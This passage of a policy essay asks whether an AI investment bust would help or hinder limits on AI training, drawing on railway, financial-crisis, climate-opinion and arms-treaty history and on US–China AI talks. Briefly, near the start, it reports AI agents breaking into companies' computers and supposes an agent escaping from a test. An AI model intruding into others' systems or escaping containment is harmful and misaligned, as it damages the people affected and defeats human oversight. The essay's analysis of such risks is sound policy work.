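When Leicht wrote, most of the evidence for catastrophic risk came from forecasts and laboratory tests. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had broken into some companies' computers, causing losses that didn't depend on Nvidia's share price. A bust would therefore weaken concern about AI less than it would have when he wrote.

The politics of the autumn give this some support. The employees' statement on pacing and the state lawmakers' letter both came before the Nasdaq peaked. At the end of November, after weeks of falling prices, Amodei was still calling for a pacing law, and newspapers were still covering it. But this is a very weak test, because it covers only two months of a sell-off that might turn out to be a correction.

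There is also evidence against it. In November, the White House asked for limits on companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents, the same area in which the companies had just done harm. The administration evidently did not think the summer's break-ins had made it too embarrassing to seek relief for the industry.

Lawmakers also tend to respond to an incident with rules about that kind of incident. If an agent escapes from a test, the natural responses are better isolation, outside inspection, compulsory reporting and liability for damage. A sceptic like Scherer could support all of these, because an unreliable machine with access to other people's computers needs supervision even if it isn't very capable. Supporting a cap on training also requires believing that larger models will be much more dangerous than present ones, and a bust that people blamed on disappointing technology would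 weaken that belief.

### What governments did about railways

Railways, like AI, were a useful technology that attracted far too much money, and they outlasted the crash. Britain passed its main railway regulation before the crash. William Gladstone, then the minister responsible for trade, got the Railway Regulation Act through Parliament in August 1844. Every new line had to run at least one train each way on weekdays, averaging at least 12 miles an hour, with seats and protection from the weather, for no more than a penny a mile. The Act also let the government buy a new railway after 21 years, or revise its charges if it was making more than 10% a year. No government ever used the power to buy. Gladstone had wanted stronger powers but gave some up after the companies protested.

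Railway shares roughly doubled before peaking in August 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. Parliament authorised more than 9,000 miles of line between 1844 and 1847, much of it after share prices had started to fall, and companies never built about a third of those miles. Many companies had a legal duty to build lines they couldn't pay for. In 1850 Parliament passed an Act that let them abandon those lines and wind themselves up. An AI equivalent would release neoclouds from contracts for chips and power they no longer wanted.

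The crash also exposed bad accounting. George Hudson, the country's most powerful railway promoter, had paid dividends out of money shareholders had put in for construction. A committee of the House of Lords recommended independent audits in 1849. Parliament did not impose a standard form of accounts on the railways until 1868, after another financial crisis.

The American sequence took longer. In September 1873 the bank Jay Cooke & Company failed because it couldn't sell enough bonds for a railway to the Pacific, and a panic followed. Midwestern farmers had by then been complaining about railway charges for years. Many belonged to the Grange, a farmers' association, so the resulting state laws became known as Granger laws. Illinois and Minnesota passed the first of them in 1871, before the panic, and Iowa and Wisconsin followed in 1874. The laws set maximum charges or created commissions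 to do so.

The railways fought back in court and in the legislatures. In 1877 the US Supreme Court upheld the states' power to regulate railway prices, but Wisconsin had already repealed most of its law, and Iowa repealed its own the next year. In October 1886 the Court ruled that states could not regulate journeys that crossed their borders. Only Congress could regulate those journeys, and it passed the Interstate Commerce Act in February 1887. The Act required "reasonable and just" charges, banned secret discounts and created a federal commission. Courts soon weakened the commission, which couldn't set maximum rates until 1906.

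The panic of 1873 does not explain well a federal law passed more than 13 years later. The panic made farmers poorer and angrier, but they had organised before it, and the Supreme Court's ruling determined when the law passed. If AI follows the same pattern, the existing campaigns over data centres and state AI laws may matter more than when a bust happens.

None of these laws addressed the physical danger of trains. Britain required better brakes and signalling in August 1889, less than three months after runaway carriages killed about 80 people near Armagh, many of them children on a Sunday school outing. The United States required automatic couplers and power brakes in March 1893, after years in which thousands of railway workers had been killed or maimed. Both the financial laws and the safety laws addressed the kind of harm that had prompted them. By that pattern, another serious AI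 incident would do more to bring about limits on AI than a bust would.

### What Congress passed after 2000 and 2008

More recent American laws fit the pattern too. After the Nasdaq began to fall in March 2000, Congress went nearly two years without attempting a major reform. Then the energy company Enron collapsed in December 2001, and people learned it had hidden its debts. The House passed a fairly mild bill the following April. In June WorldCom admitted to a much larger accounting fraud, and five weeks later President Bush signed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which only three members of the House and no senators had opposed.

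The Act made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to oversee auditors. It also stopped auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audited. The technology bust had ruined thousands of internet companies, but Congress regulated accountants because accounting scandals finally prompted it to act.

The Dodd-Frank Act became law 22 months after Lehman Brothers failed. It tightened supervision of the largest banks, restricted their speculation with their own money (the Volcker Rule), and created a bureau to protect borrowers. The law review article *Dodd-Frank* (2013) calls it an intricate reaction to the last crisis that didn't concisely address the fundamental flaws in how the government regulates Wall Street.

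But one section of Dodd-Frank had nothing to do with the crisis. It made companies report whether their products contained tin, tungsten, tantalum or gold from mines that funded armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. A bipartisan group of senators had introduced a bill on the subject in 2009, so they had a finished proposal to attach to the banking bill. This is the most encouraging precedent for anyone who hopes to use financial reform to pass unrelated rules. However, it was a reporting requirement that cost companies fairly little. A duty to report large training runs would be a closer match than a training cap, which would meet far more resistance.

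### Why reforms fade

A limit that passed might still be weakened later. John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, describes how this usually happens to financial reforms in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). Banks normally win because investors, though numerous, are scattered, and each has too little at stake to spend much on politics. After a crash, the public is angry enough for an ambitious politician to organise it and pass a law. Once attention moves on, regulators hesitate over the details and bring fewer cases, and eventually legislators cut the law back. Coffee calls this the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

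*The retreat from systemic risk regulation* (Coffee, 2018) describes how Dodd-Frank was weakened after it passed. Regulators drafted rules on bankers' bonuses but never adopted them. A court struck down a rule that would have helped shareholders nominate directors. The Act originally applied stricter rules to banks with at least $50 billion in assets, but Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018. Silicon Valley Bank had about $209 billion, below the new threshold, when it failed five years later, although supervisors might have missed its problems under the old threshold too.

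The reforms that followed the crash of 1929 lasted about half a century. Coffee suggests that the public had clearer villains then, and that the laws were aimed at them. Voters understood a law that separated ordinary banks from stock-market speculation. Few people care about the exact asset threshold at which a bank becomes dangerous, so the industry could get it changed quietly. A training limit of 10^24 operations has the same weakness. A lobbyist could ask for 10^25, which sounds like a technical adjustment but permits a run ten times as large. A ban on a named activity, such as letting AI systems design their successors without human approval, might be easier for voters to defend.

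Coffee traces the cycle back to the South Sea Bubble of 1720, after which, he writes, Parliament banned companies formed without its permission or the Crown's. But Parliament passed that Act in June 1720, before the shares collapsed over the following months. He gives a better explanation in a footnote, where he writes that the South Sea Company supported the Act to get rid of competitors. Large AI developers might support a limit on training for the same reason.

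He also finds that Europe was slower both to pass reforms after 2008 and to undo them. No party can take control of the European Union in one election, so lobbyists there have no single leader to win over. In the United States, an AI limit that one party passed after a bust could be undone as soon as the other party won.

### Whether laws made in a crisis are bad laws

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, accepts that crashes produce reform but thinks the results are usually poor. In *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), she compared the Act's corporate governance rules with the research available when Congress voted, and called the rules "ill-conceived". For example, the Act required a company's audit committee to consist entirely of independent directors. *Quack Corporate Governance* (2005), a shorter version of the paper, reported that none of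 the studies of these committees and company performance had found that independence made a difference.

Her explanation is close to Kingdon's. Congress had to be seen to act before the midterm elections, and it picked up ideas that advocates had been promoting for years for other reasons. In *Dodd-Frank's Regulatory Morass*, Romano later made a similar complaint about the next big reform, blaming the cost of implementing it on its political origins.

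Others disagree about Sarbanes-Oxley. Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, acknowledges uneven drafting but says the Act appears to have improved how companies are run, and that no one yet had definitive data on whether some of its provisions were worth their cost. Coffee replies to Romano that legislators soon repair the flaws in such laws. For instance, auditors' checks on internal controls proved too expensive for small companies, so regulators relaxed the requirement and Congress later exempted many newer companies. He worries more that useful parts are removed along with the flaws. If reform is possible only after a crash, it won't happen if lawmakers wait for a calmer time.

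Romano's criticism has some force against an AI limit. Legislators who wrote one in a few weeks would have to set a threshold for computing operations, decide which research to cover and say who could grant exceptions, with little evidence to guide them. She recommends safeguards for emergency legislation, and in later work she favours laws that expire unless legislators renew them. But a five-year AI law passed at the start of a three-year bust would come up for renewal two years into the recovery, when developers could again afford larger training runs and more lobbyists.

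### Whether hard times reduce concern about distant dangers

People who lose their jobs have a more pressing worry than a danger that may be decades away. Climate change is the best-studied case. In Yale University's surveys, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in late 2008 to 57% in January 2010, while unemployment rose to about 10%.

Kahn and Kotchen (2011), in *Business cycle effects on concern about climate change*, asked whether the recession was responsible. They compared state unemployment rates with Google searches and national opinion surveys. When a state's unemployment rose, its residents searched less for "global warming" and more for "unemployment", and the size of the effect depended on the state's politics. In the surveys, people in states where unemployment had risen were less likely to think that global warming was happening and less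 likely to support policies against it.

The surveys questioned different people each time, so they can't show whether anyone who lost a job changed their mind. Matto Mildenberger and Anthony Leiserowitz used a survey that questioned the same 1,043 Americans in 2008 and 2011, and compared their answers with changes in their finances and local economies. People whose circumstances had got worse were hardly any more likely than others to stop believing in climate change or to give it a lower priority. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz concluded that the fall in belief had more to do with people taking cues from politicians they trusted. Republican leaders became much more hostile to climate policy in those years.

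The panel is better evidence about belief, because it compares each person with their own earlier answers, but it would miss an effect that reached everyone equally, such as news about banks crowding out news about the climate. Google searches measure attention, and people can stop looking something up while still believing in it. So both results may be right, with recessions reducing attention to a distant danger without changing most people's beliefs.

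A policy window depends on attention, but a recession doesn't rule out action. In June 2009, with U.S. unemployment at 9.5%, the House narrowly passed a bill to cap the country's carbon emissions. Opponents said it would destroy jobs, and the Senate never voted on it. An AI limit might be easier to defend in a recession than a carbon cap, because it wouldn't raise household bills and many voters already think AI threatens their jobs. But those voters might prefer a law against replacing workers, which wouldn't limit the training of AI models.

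If Mildenberger and Leiserowitz are right about political cues, public fear of AI would depend less on the depth of a bust than on what politicians said. Leicht's prediction would come true if the politicians whom worried voters trust decided that the danger had been hype. Sanders had not decided this when Scherer wrote his essay, and Scherer criticized him for it.

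## Whether an opening at home would lead to an agreement between states

Even if Congress responded to a bust by limiting AI training, an international agreement would still require other states, above all China, to accept similar limits. Those who expect a bust to help can cite the 2008 financial crisis, which began in American mortgages and led within two years to banking standards for most of the world's large economies.

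### How the crash of 2008 led to international rules

The leaders of the G20, a group of 19 large economies and the European Union, first met in November 2008, two months after Lehman Brothers failed. At their second meeting, in April 2009, they created the Financial Stability Board (FSB). The FSB looks for dangers in the world's financial system, coordinates the work of national regulators, and checks whether its members have kept their promises, though it cannot force them to.

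Basel III, named after the Swiss city where bank supervisors meet, is a set of minimum standards for banks. The most important one concerns capital, the money from shareholders that absorbs a bank's losses before anyone else loses money. If a bank had lent $100 billion to ordinary companies, the previous standards required only $2 billion of its ordinary shareholders' money behind those loans. Basel III raised the figure to $7 billion. It also required banks to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive a month of heavy withdrawals.

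Supervisors agreed on the 7% on 12 September 2010, just under two years after Lehman's failure. They could move that fast because they already had international bodies to work through and earlier standards to amend. The Basel Committee, which wrote the standards, had already produced two sets. It was created in 1974, after the collapse of a German bank caused losses in several other countries. The FSB replaced the Financial Stability Forum, which the largest rich economies had set up in 1999 after a financial crisis in Asia. The G20 had also existed since 1999, as a meeting of finance ministers and central bankers.

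Supervisors also made Basel III easier to accept by giving banks until 2019 to comply in full. They left the hardest part for later, and did not agree on how far a bank may use its own estimates of risk to reduce the capital it needs until December 2017.

The United States has been slow to adopt that last part. In July 2023 American regulators proposed a version that would have raised capital requirements for large banks by about 16%. The banks campaigned against it, and in September 2024 the Federal Reserve outlined a version that would raise them by 9% for the largest banks. At the start of 2026 neither was in force, and the Federal Reserve was preparing another proposal. Britain had put off its own rules until 2027 to see what the Americans would do, and the European Union had postponed the part that covers banks' trading. One large country therefore held up the others, even though the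 danger was well understood and the countries were not in an arms race.

### What a crisis needs before it produces an agreement

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) make the fullest attempt to apply this history to AI in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House. They think binding international rules on AI are close to impossible for now. The United States sees no reason to restrict its own companies by treaty when it could do so by law, and China can't accept inspectors looking at its models' weights. They argue that only a crisis is likely to change this, so governments should prepare for one.

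They compare the financial crisis with the Covid-19 pandemic and with WannaCry, a piece of malicious software that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 100 countries within a day in May 2017. Four things seem to determine whether a crisis leads to lasting rules:

- people see it as a shared emergency and not as somebody's isolated failure;
- officials with accepted authority can take decisions quickly;
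- institutions already exist to carry those decisions out;
- the most important players gain from cooperating.

The financial crisis met all four conditions. WannaCry led Britain to reorganise its response to cyberattacks but produced very little international regulation, because no international body was responsible for the problem. During the pandemic, governments mostly acted on their own even though the World Health Organization existed.

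In the financial scenario that Wilkinson and colleagues describe, AI systems fail and markets freeze as a result. A government that wanted to restrict those systems would then have an obvious argument, because they had caused the damage. An AI investment bust, in which investors lose money on data centres, would be a different event, even if share prices fell in the same way.

Basel III directly addressed the problem that prompted it. Banks had failed because they held too little capital, and the new standards made them hold more. An AI bust would happen because investments earned too little, so it would most naturally lead to international rules on loans to data centres, circular deals and the exposure of insurers and pension funds. The Financial Stability Board already exists to deal with such risks and could probably get something agreed in a year or two. This would be useful, but governments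 might then think they had dealt with AI.

A bust would also do badly on the fourth condition. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that the best prospects come from economic crises that hit all the major powers equally. In 2008 American and European banks failed together and Chinese exports collapsed, so nobody gained from the others' trouble. Losses on American AI companies would fall mainly on the United States and on foreigners who had invested there. An economy-wide crash would spread the losses more evenly, but the problem that states shared would then be the crash rather than AI.

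Chernobyl, another of their examples, is encouraging because it led Cold War rivals to agree. The reactor exploded in April 1986, and by September the members of the International Atomic Energy Agency had adopted two conventions. These covered warning other countries about an accident and helping them afterwards, but didn't limit the number or type of reactors anyone could build. If the worst nuclear accident in history led first to a duty to notify, an AI investment bust seems unlikely to lead straight to a cap on training.

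### London in 1933 and Washington in 1922

A crash that hurts every country doesn't by itself lead them to an agreement. In June 1933, in the depths of the Depression, delegates from 66 countries met in London for the World Economic Conference, hoping to stabilise exchange rates and reduce tariffs. President Roosevelt had taken the dollar off gold that spring and wanted American prices to rise, and a promise to hold the dollar steady would have made that harder. On 3 July he publicly rejected any such promise, and the conference broke up later that month having achieved almost nothing. The United States, Britain and France did reach a loose understanding on currencies in 1936, when recovery was under way.

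Roosevelt's choice is what one should expect from a leader whose voters are out of work, because international cooperation would have limited what he could do for them. After an economy-wide crash, a president might see an AI treaty similarly.

The Washington Naval Treaty is a better precedent for the hopeful view. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were building battleships they could barely afford. The American economy was just coming out of a sharp depression, Britain owed enormous war debts, and the navy was taking about a third of the Japanese government's budget. In November 1921 the US secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference by offering to scrap 30 American warships, about half of them unfinished. Less than three months later, five countries signed a treaty that stopped nearly all construction of new battleships for ten years and fixed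 the total tonnage of their battleships, in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3 for the United States, Britain and Japan.

Historians attribute the agreement partly to budget pressure. They also point to public revulsion after the war, Britain's wish to please Washington, and American codebreakers, who had read Tokyo's instructions to its delegates and knew the lowest terms they could accept. Still, states destroyed expensive equipment that they had already half paid for, which suggests that idle capacity needn't prevent a limit.

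But governments paid for the battleships, so the treaty saved them money. Investors and lenders pay for most frontier training, so a cap on it would save the US Treasury very little. The saving would be larger if the government had rescued a developer and was covering its losses, or if public money paid for some of the training, as it does in China.

The naval treaty limited battleships tightly but allowed any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons, and the navies soon began competing to build those. A cap on the largest AI training runs could likewise push developers to compete on smaller runs and better algorithms.

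### Which country a bust would weaken

American companies have raised far more private money for AI than Chinese ones, so they have more to lose when investors leave. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes a scenario in which American developers, short of cash, dismiss staff, raise prices and seek defence and intelligence contracts because the government pays reliably. Chinese developers, who also get state money and concentrate on small, cheap models that anyone can download, would win customers in poorer countries. Washington might respond with more export controls. The two countries' approaches to regulation would move further apart, with China promoting civilian products abroad while the United States and its allies concentrated on military uses.

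The argument partly assumes that language models were reaching a plateau in late 2025, but they have improved a great deal since. It may also overestimate how much defence work could help. In the summer of 2025, the Pentagon gave Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, which together came to about 0.1% of what five companies planned to invest in 2026. The military would have to spend vastly more to replace the investors. An economy-wide crash would also hurt China by reducing its exports and the tax revenue that supports its developers.

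If the Pentagon were the main customer for frontier models, a treaty limiting training would be arms control, and inspectors would be asking to enter buildings where secret work was done. Wilkinson and colleagues list distrust over military capabilities among the reasons that rivals already can't agree. But a government that was its developers' largest customer would find it easy to tell them to slow down, if it wanted to.

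### How quickly China would catch up

Scher and colleagues thought the most advanced Chinese company might catch up within six months if the United States paused alone. An essay in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and politics, suggests catching up would take longer because Chinese developers rely on having someone to follow.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The think tank IFP estimates that the leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put the Americans about 13 months ahead. It attributes the gap of roughly six months between the expected and actual leads to distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. An essay in ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", after cyclists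 who ride behind a leader to avoid the wind. Followers also read about methods that have already worked, buy training data more cheaply a few months later, and sometimes steal. The essay estimates that the American lead would be 13 to 14 months if China couldn't follow in these ways.

These figures are rough, and the estimate for distillation rests on a few experiments, but they change the estimate of how long Chinese developers would need to overtake American ones in a bust. Suppose American progress falls to half its old pace and Chinese developers' own efforts continue as before. A seven-month lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear in 14 months. But the Chinese developers would have less to copy as they caught up, so to overtake they would have to make up the whole 13.5 months by their own work, which would take 27 months.

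| Pace of American progress | Pace of Chinese developers' own progress | Months to close a lead of 7 | Months to close a lead of 13.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | Unchanged | 14 | 27 |
| None | Unchanged | 7 | 13.5 |
| Half | Three-quarters | 28 | 54 |
| Half | Half | Never | Never |

In the first row, the visible gap would narrow well before it closed. After a year, the US lead without Chinese copying would be down to 7.5 months. If copying still halved it, Chinese models would be less than four months behind. Officials in Washington would probably be alarmed by then, whatever the longer calculation implied.

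IFP's comparison of computing power gives another reason to expect a slow change. If a 16-fold advantage gives the United States a 13-month lead, each halving of that advantage would shorten the lead by about 3.25 months, since 16 is one doubled four times. American chips would still be there after a bust, so even if no American company added computing power, China's would have to double once to take 3.25 months off the lead and four times to eliminate it.

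ChinaTalk examines a deliberate slowdown, though, so its conclusion that the United States could regulate on its own doesn't fully apply to a bust. One of the two policies it considers would have developers wait longer before releasing new models. Chinese developers would then get their material later too, so the true gap might hardly change. A company running out of money would instead release whatever it had.

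A developer short of money might also become less careful about its customers. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect people who collect answers in bulk. Anthropic says early evidence suggests this has cut the harvested data by 90% to 99%. ChinaTalk describes an Alibaba harvesting campaign of 151 million exchanges. Resellers in China pay for much of their access through foreign intermediaries, and a developer that needed every sale to pay its next chip bill would be strongly tempted to ask them fewer questions. Layoffs would also put experienced researchers on the job market. For the first year or so, a bust could slow the leader down and make it easier to follow.

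### Whether either side would want a freeze

A country losing its lead in AI would probably want to stop the race while it is still ahead, but its rival would see the same trend and so have a reason to keep going.

An example shows when the United States and China might both agree to a freeze. Suppose the advantages of AI add up to 100, and a freeze today would leave 70 with the United States and 30 with China. If they race instead, each gets whatever share the race produces, minus 10 for the money spent and the danger of an accident. The numbers are invented, and the example assumes that both governments expect the same result from a race.

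| Expected split from racing (US–China) | Cost of the race to each | US: freeze or race | China: freeze or race | Who refuses a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–10, a boom that widens the lead | 10 | 70 or 80 | 30 or 0 | The United States |
| 70–30, a lead that holds steady | 10 | 70 or 60 | 30 or 20 | Nobody |
| 50–50, a bust that erases the lead | 10 | 70 or 40 | 30 or 40 | China |
| 50–50, the same bust with a more dangerous race | 25 | 70 or 25 | 30 or 25 | Nobody |

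During the boom, the United States has no reason to stop. After a deep bust, it would gladly stop, but China would refuse. With a cost of 10, both accept a freeze only if they expect the American share from racing to be between 60 and 80. So a moderate bust might make a deal possible if it ended American hopes of a runaway lead without giving China hopes of overtaking, whereas a boom or a deep bust would prevent one.

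The last row, in which each side loses 25 from the race, matters more. Both sides then accept a freeze for any expected American share between 45 and 95. Fear of the technology widens this range far more than any likely bust would shift the expected split. If a bust persuaded both governments that AI was less dangerous, the range would narrow just as American willingness increased.

The two governments expect different results. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former White House official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but that China is still close enough to believe it can catch up. Washington may therefore expect something like the first row and Beijing something like the third, in which case neither wants a freeze. A bust would lower American expectations but raise China's.

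The United States could still offer China concessions in return for its agreement. In the third row, each side would get 40 by racing, so both would prefer any freeze that left each with more than 40. The United States would have to give up more than 10 of its 70 to bring China above 40. It can't transfer part of its AI industry directly, but a pacing agreement could let the country that was behind keep training until it caught up, or could relax chip controls in return for inspections. An American president who agreed to such terms during a slump would be accused of surrendering to China when the industry was at its weakest.

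### What the United States could threaten

*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) starts from the same difficulty. It argues that China will not agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The threat would make racing worse for China than it is now. In the third row of the table, China would get 40 by racing, and it would prefer the freeze if throttling reduced that by more than 10.

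The naval treaty gives them some support. Hughes's proposal was attractive partly because the United States could have outbuilt everyone if the talks had failed. The treaty also shows that a country will sometimes accept a weaker position than its rivals, at least for a time. Many Japanese officers hated being allowed three ships for every five American ones, and in December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

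The most obvious thing for Washington to throttle is access to computing power. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A bust would change the value of this threat, mostly for the worse:

- Nvidia would be short of customers and would want to sell more to China, and the US government would lose its share of the proceeds if it stopped those sales.
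- Bankrupt neoclouds would be selling used chips in small lots, which are easier to smuggle.
- Chinese developers would have less reason to fear American restrictions if American developers were slowing down anyway.

The threat of a chip cutoff may already be weaker than it was. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that China has placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip Chinese buyers can get under licence. He attributes this to China's efforts to develop its own chips, which he thinks are probably many years behind. If they are, a complete cutoff would still hurt China. But China is turning down chips it could buy, so it has evidently decided to accept some harm to be rid of the threat.

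A chip glut would also give the United States more to offer China. The United States would give up little by selling chips that nobody at home wanted to rent, so it could trade them for China's acceptance of AI limits and inspections. But if the agreement later broke down, China would still have the chips and be better equipped to race.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

The American and Chinese governments began talking about AI when the American industry was near its peak. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led a first exchange in September 2026 during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, after Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Washington, both sides announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

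The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would happen "by November 2026". The Chinese text called them the AI Dialogue and said "in November 2026", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither text mentions a limit on development.

玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a Chinese commentary on the AI talks planned for November, said optimistically that the policy window had already opened. The account that published it is linked to the state broadcaster, so the commentary is a fair guide to what Beijing wanted people to think. It predicted that officials would discuss what counts as a major risk, which incidents they must report and how quickly, and how to involve other countries. It also called for some consequence for a government that failed to report. US Treasury Secretary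 Bessent hoped to exchange good practice in testing models before release and to keep human judgment in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when AI shares were well below their record. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement, and neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. At the same summit, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance, according to its foreign ministry in Yeni Şafak's *China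 hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*.

The exchange due in November was a separate meeting. The Taiwanese news site UDN reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that both sides had confirmed it for the 27th. On the 24th, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as planned for that month. In early December, it was unclear whether the delegations had met. The two presidents expected to see each other again that month in Miami at a meeting of the G20, which created the FSB.

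The arrangement between the United States and China is closer to the conventions after Chernobyl than to a limit, and even that is unfinished. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each country would first need a domestic rule requiring its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which incidents to share with each other. McGuire thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

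The dialogue could still become important, as the Financial Stability Forum did. For its first nine years the Forum did little more than host discussions, but it gave leaders something to build on when they had to act quickly. If officials spent 2027 agreeing on what counts as an incident and who answers the phone, they would be better prepared for a later crisis than the authorities were for WannaCry. The work needs a few technical staff and hardly any money, so it would still be affordable in a bust.

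A bust could also threaten the AI dialogue through trade. The AI talks grew out of the trade talks, under the same two officials, and the trade truce runs only to 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. An economy-wide crash would give both governments reasons to protect their own industries. If the truce collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily collapse too.

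Chan also thinks Trump was willing to talk because his confidence in the American lead gives him more leeway to approve these discussions. A bust would damage that confidence. Trump might then want a freeze more but find it harder to ask for one, because Beijing and the remaining Nvidia shareholders would take the request as a sign that he thought the United States was losing.
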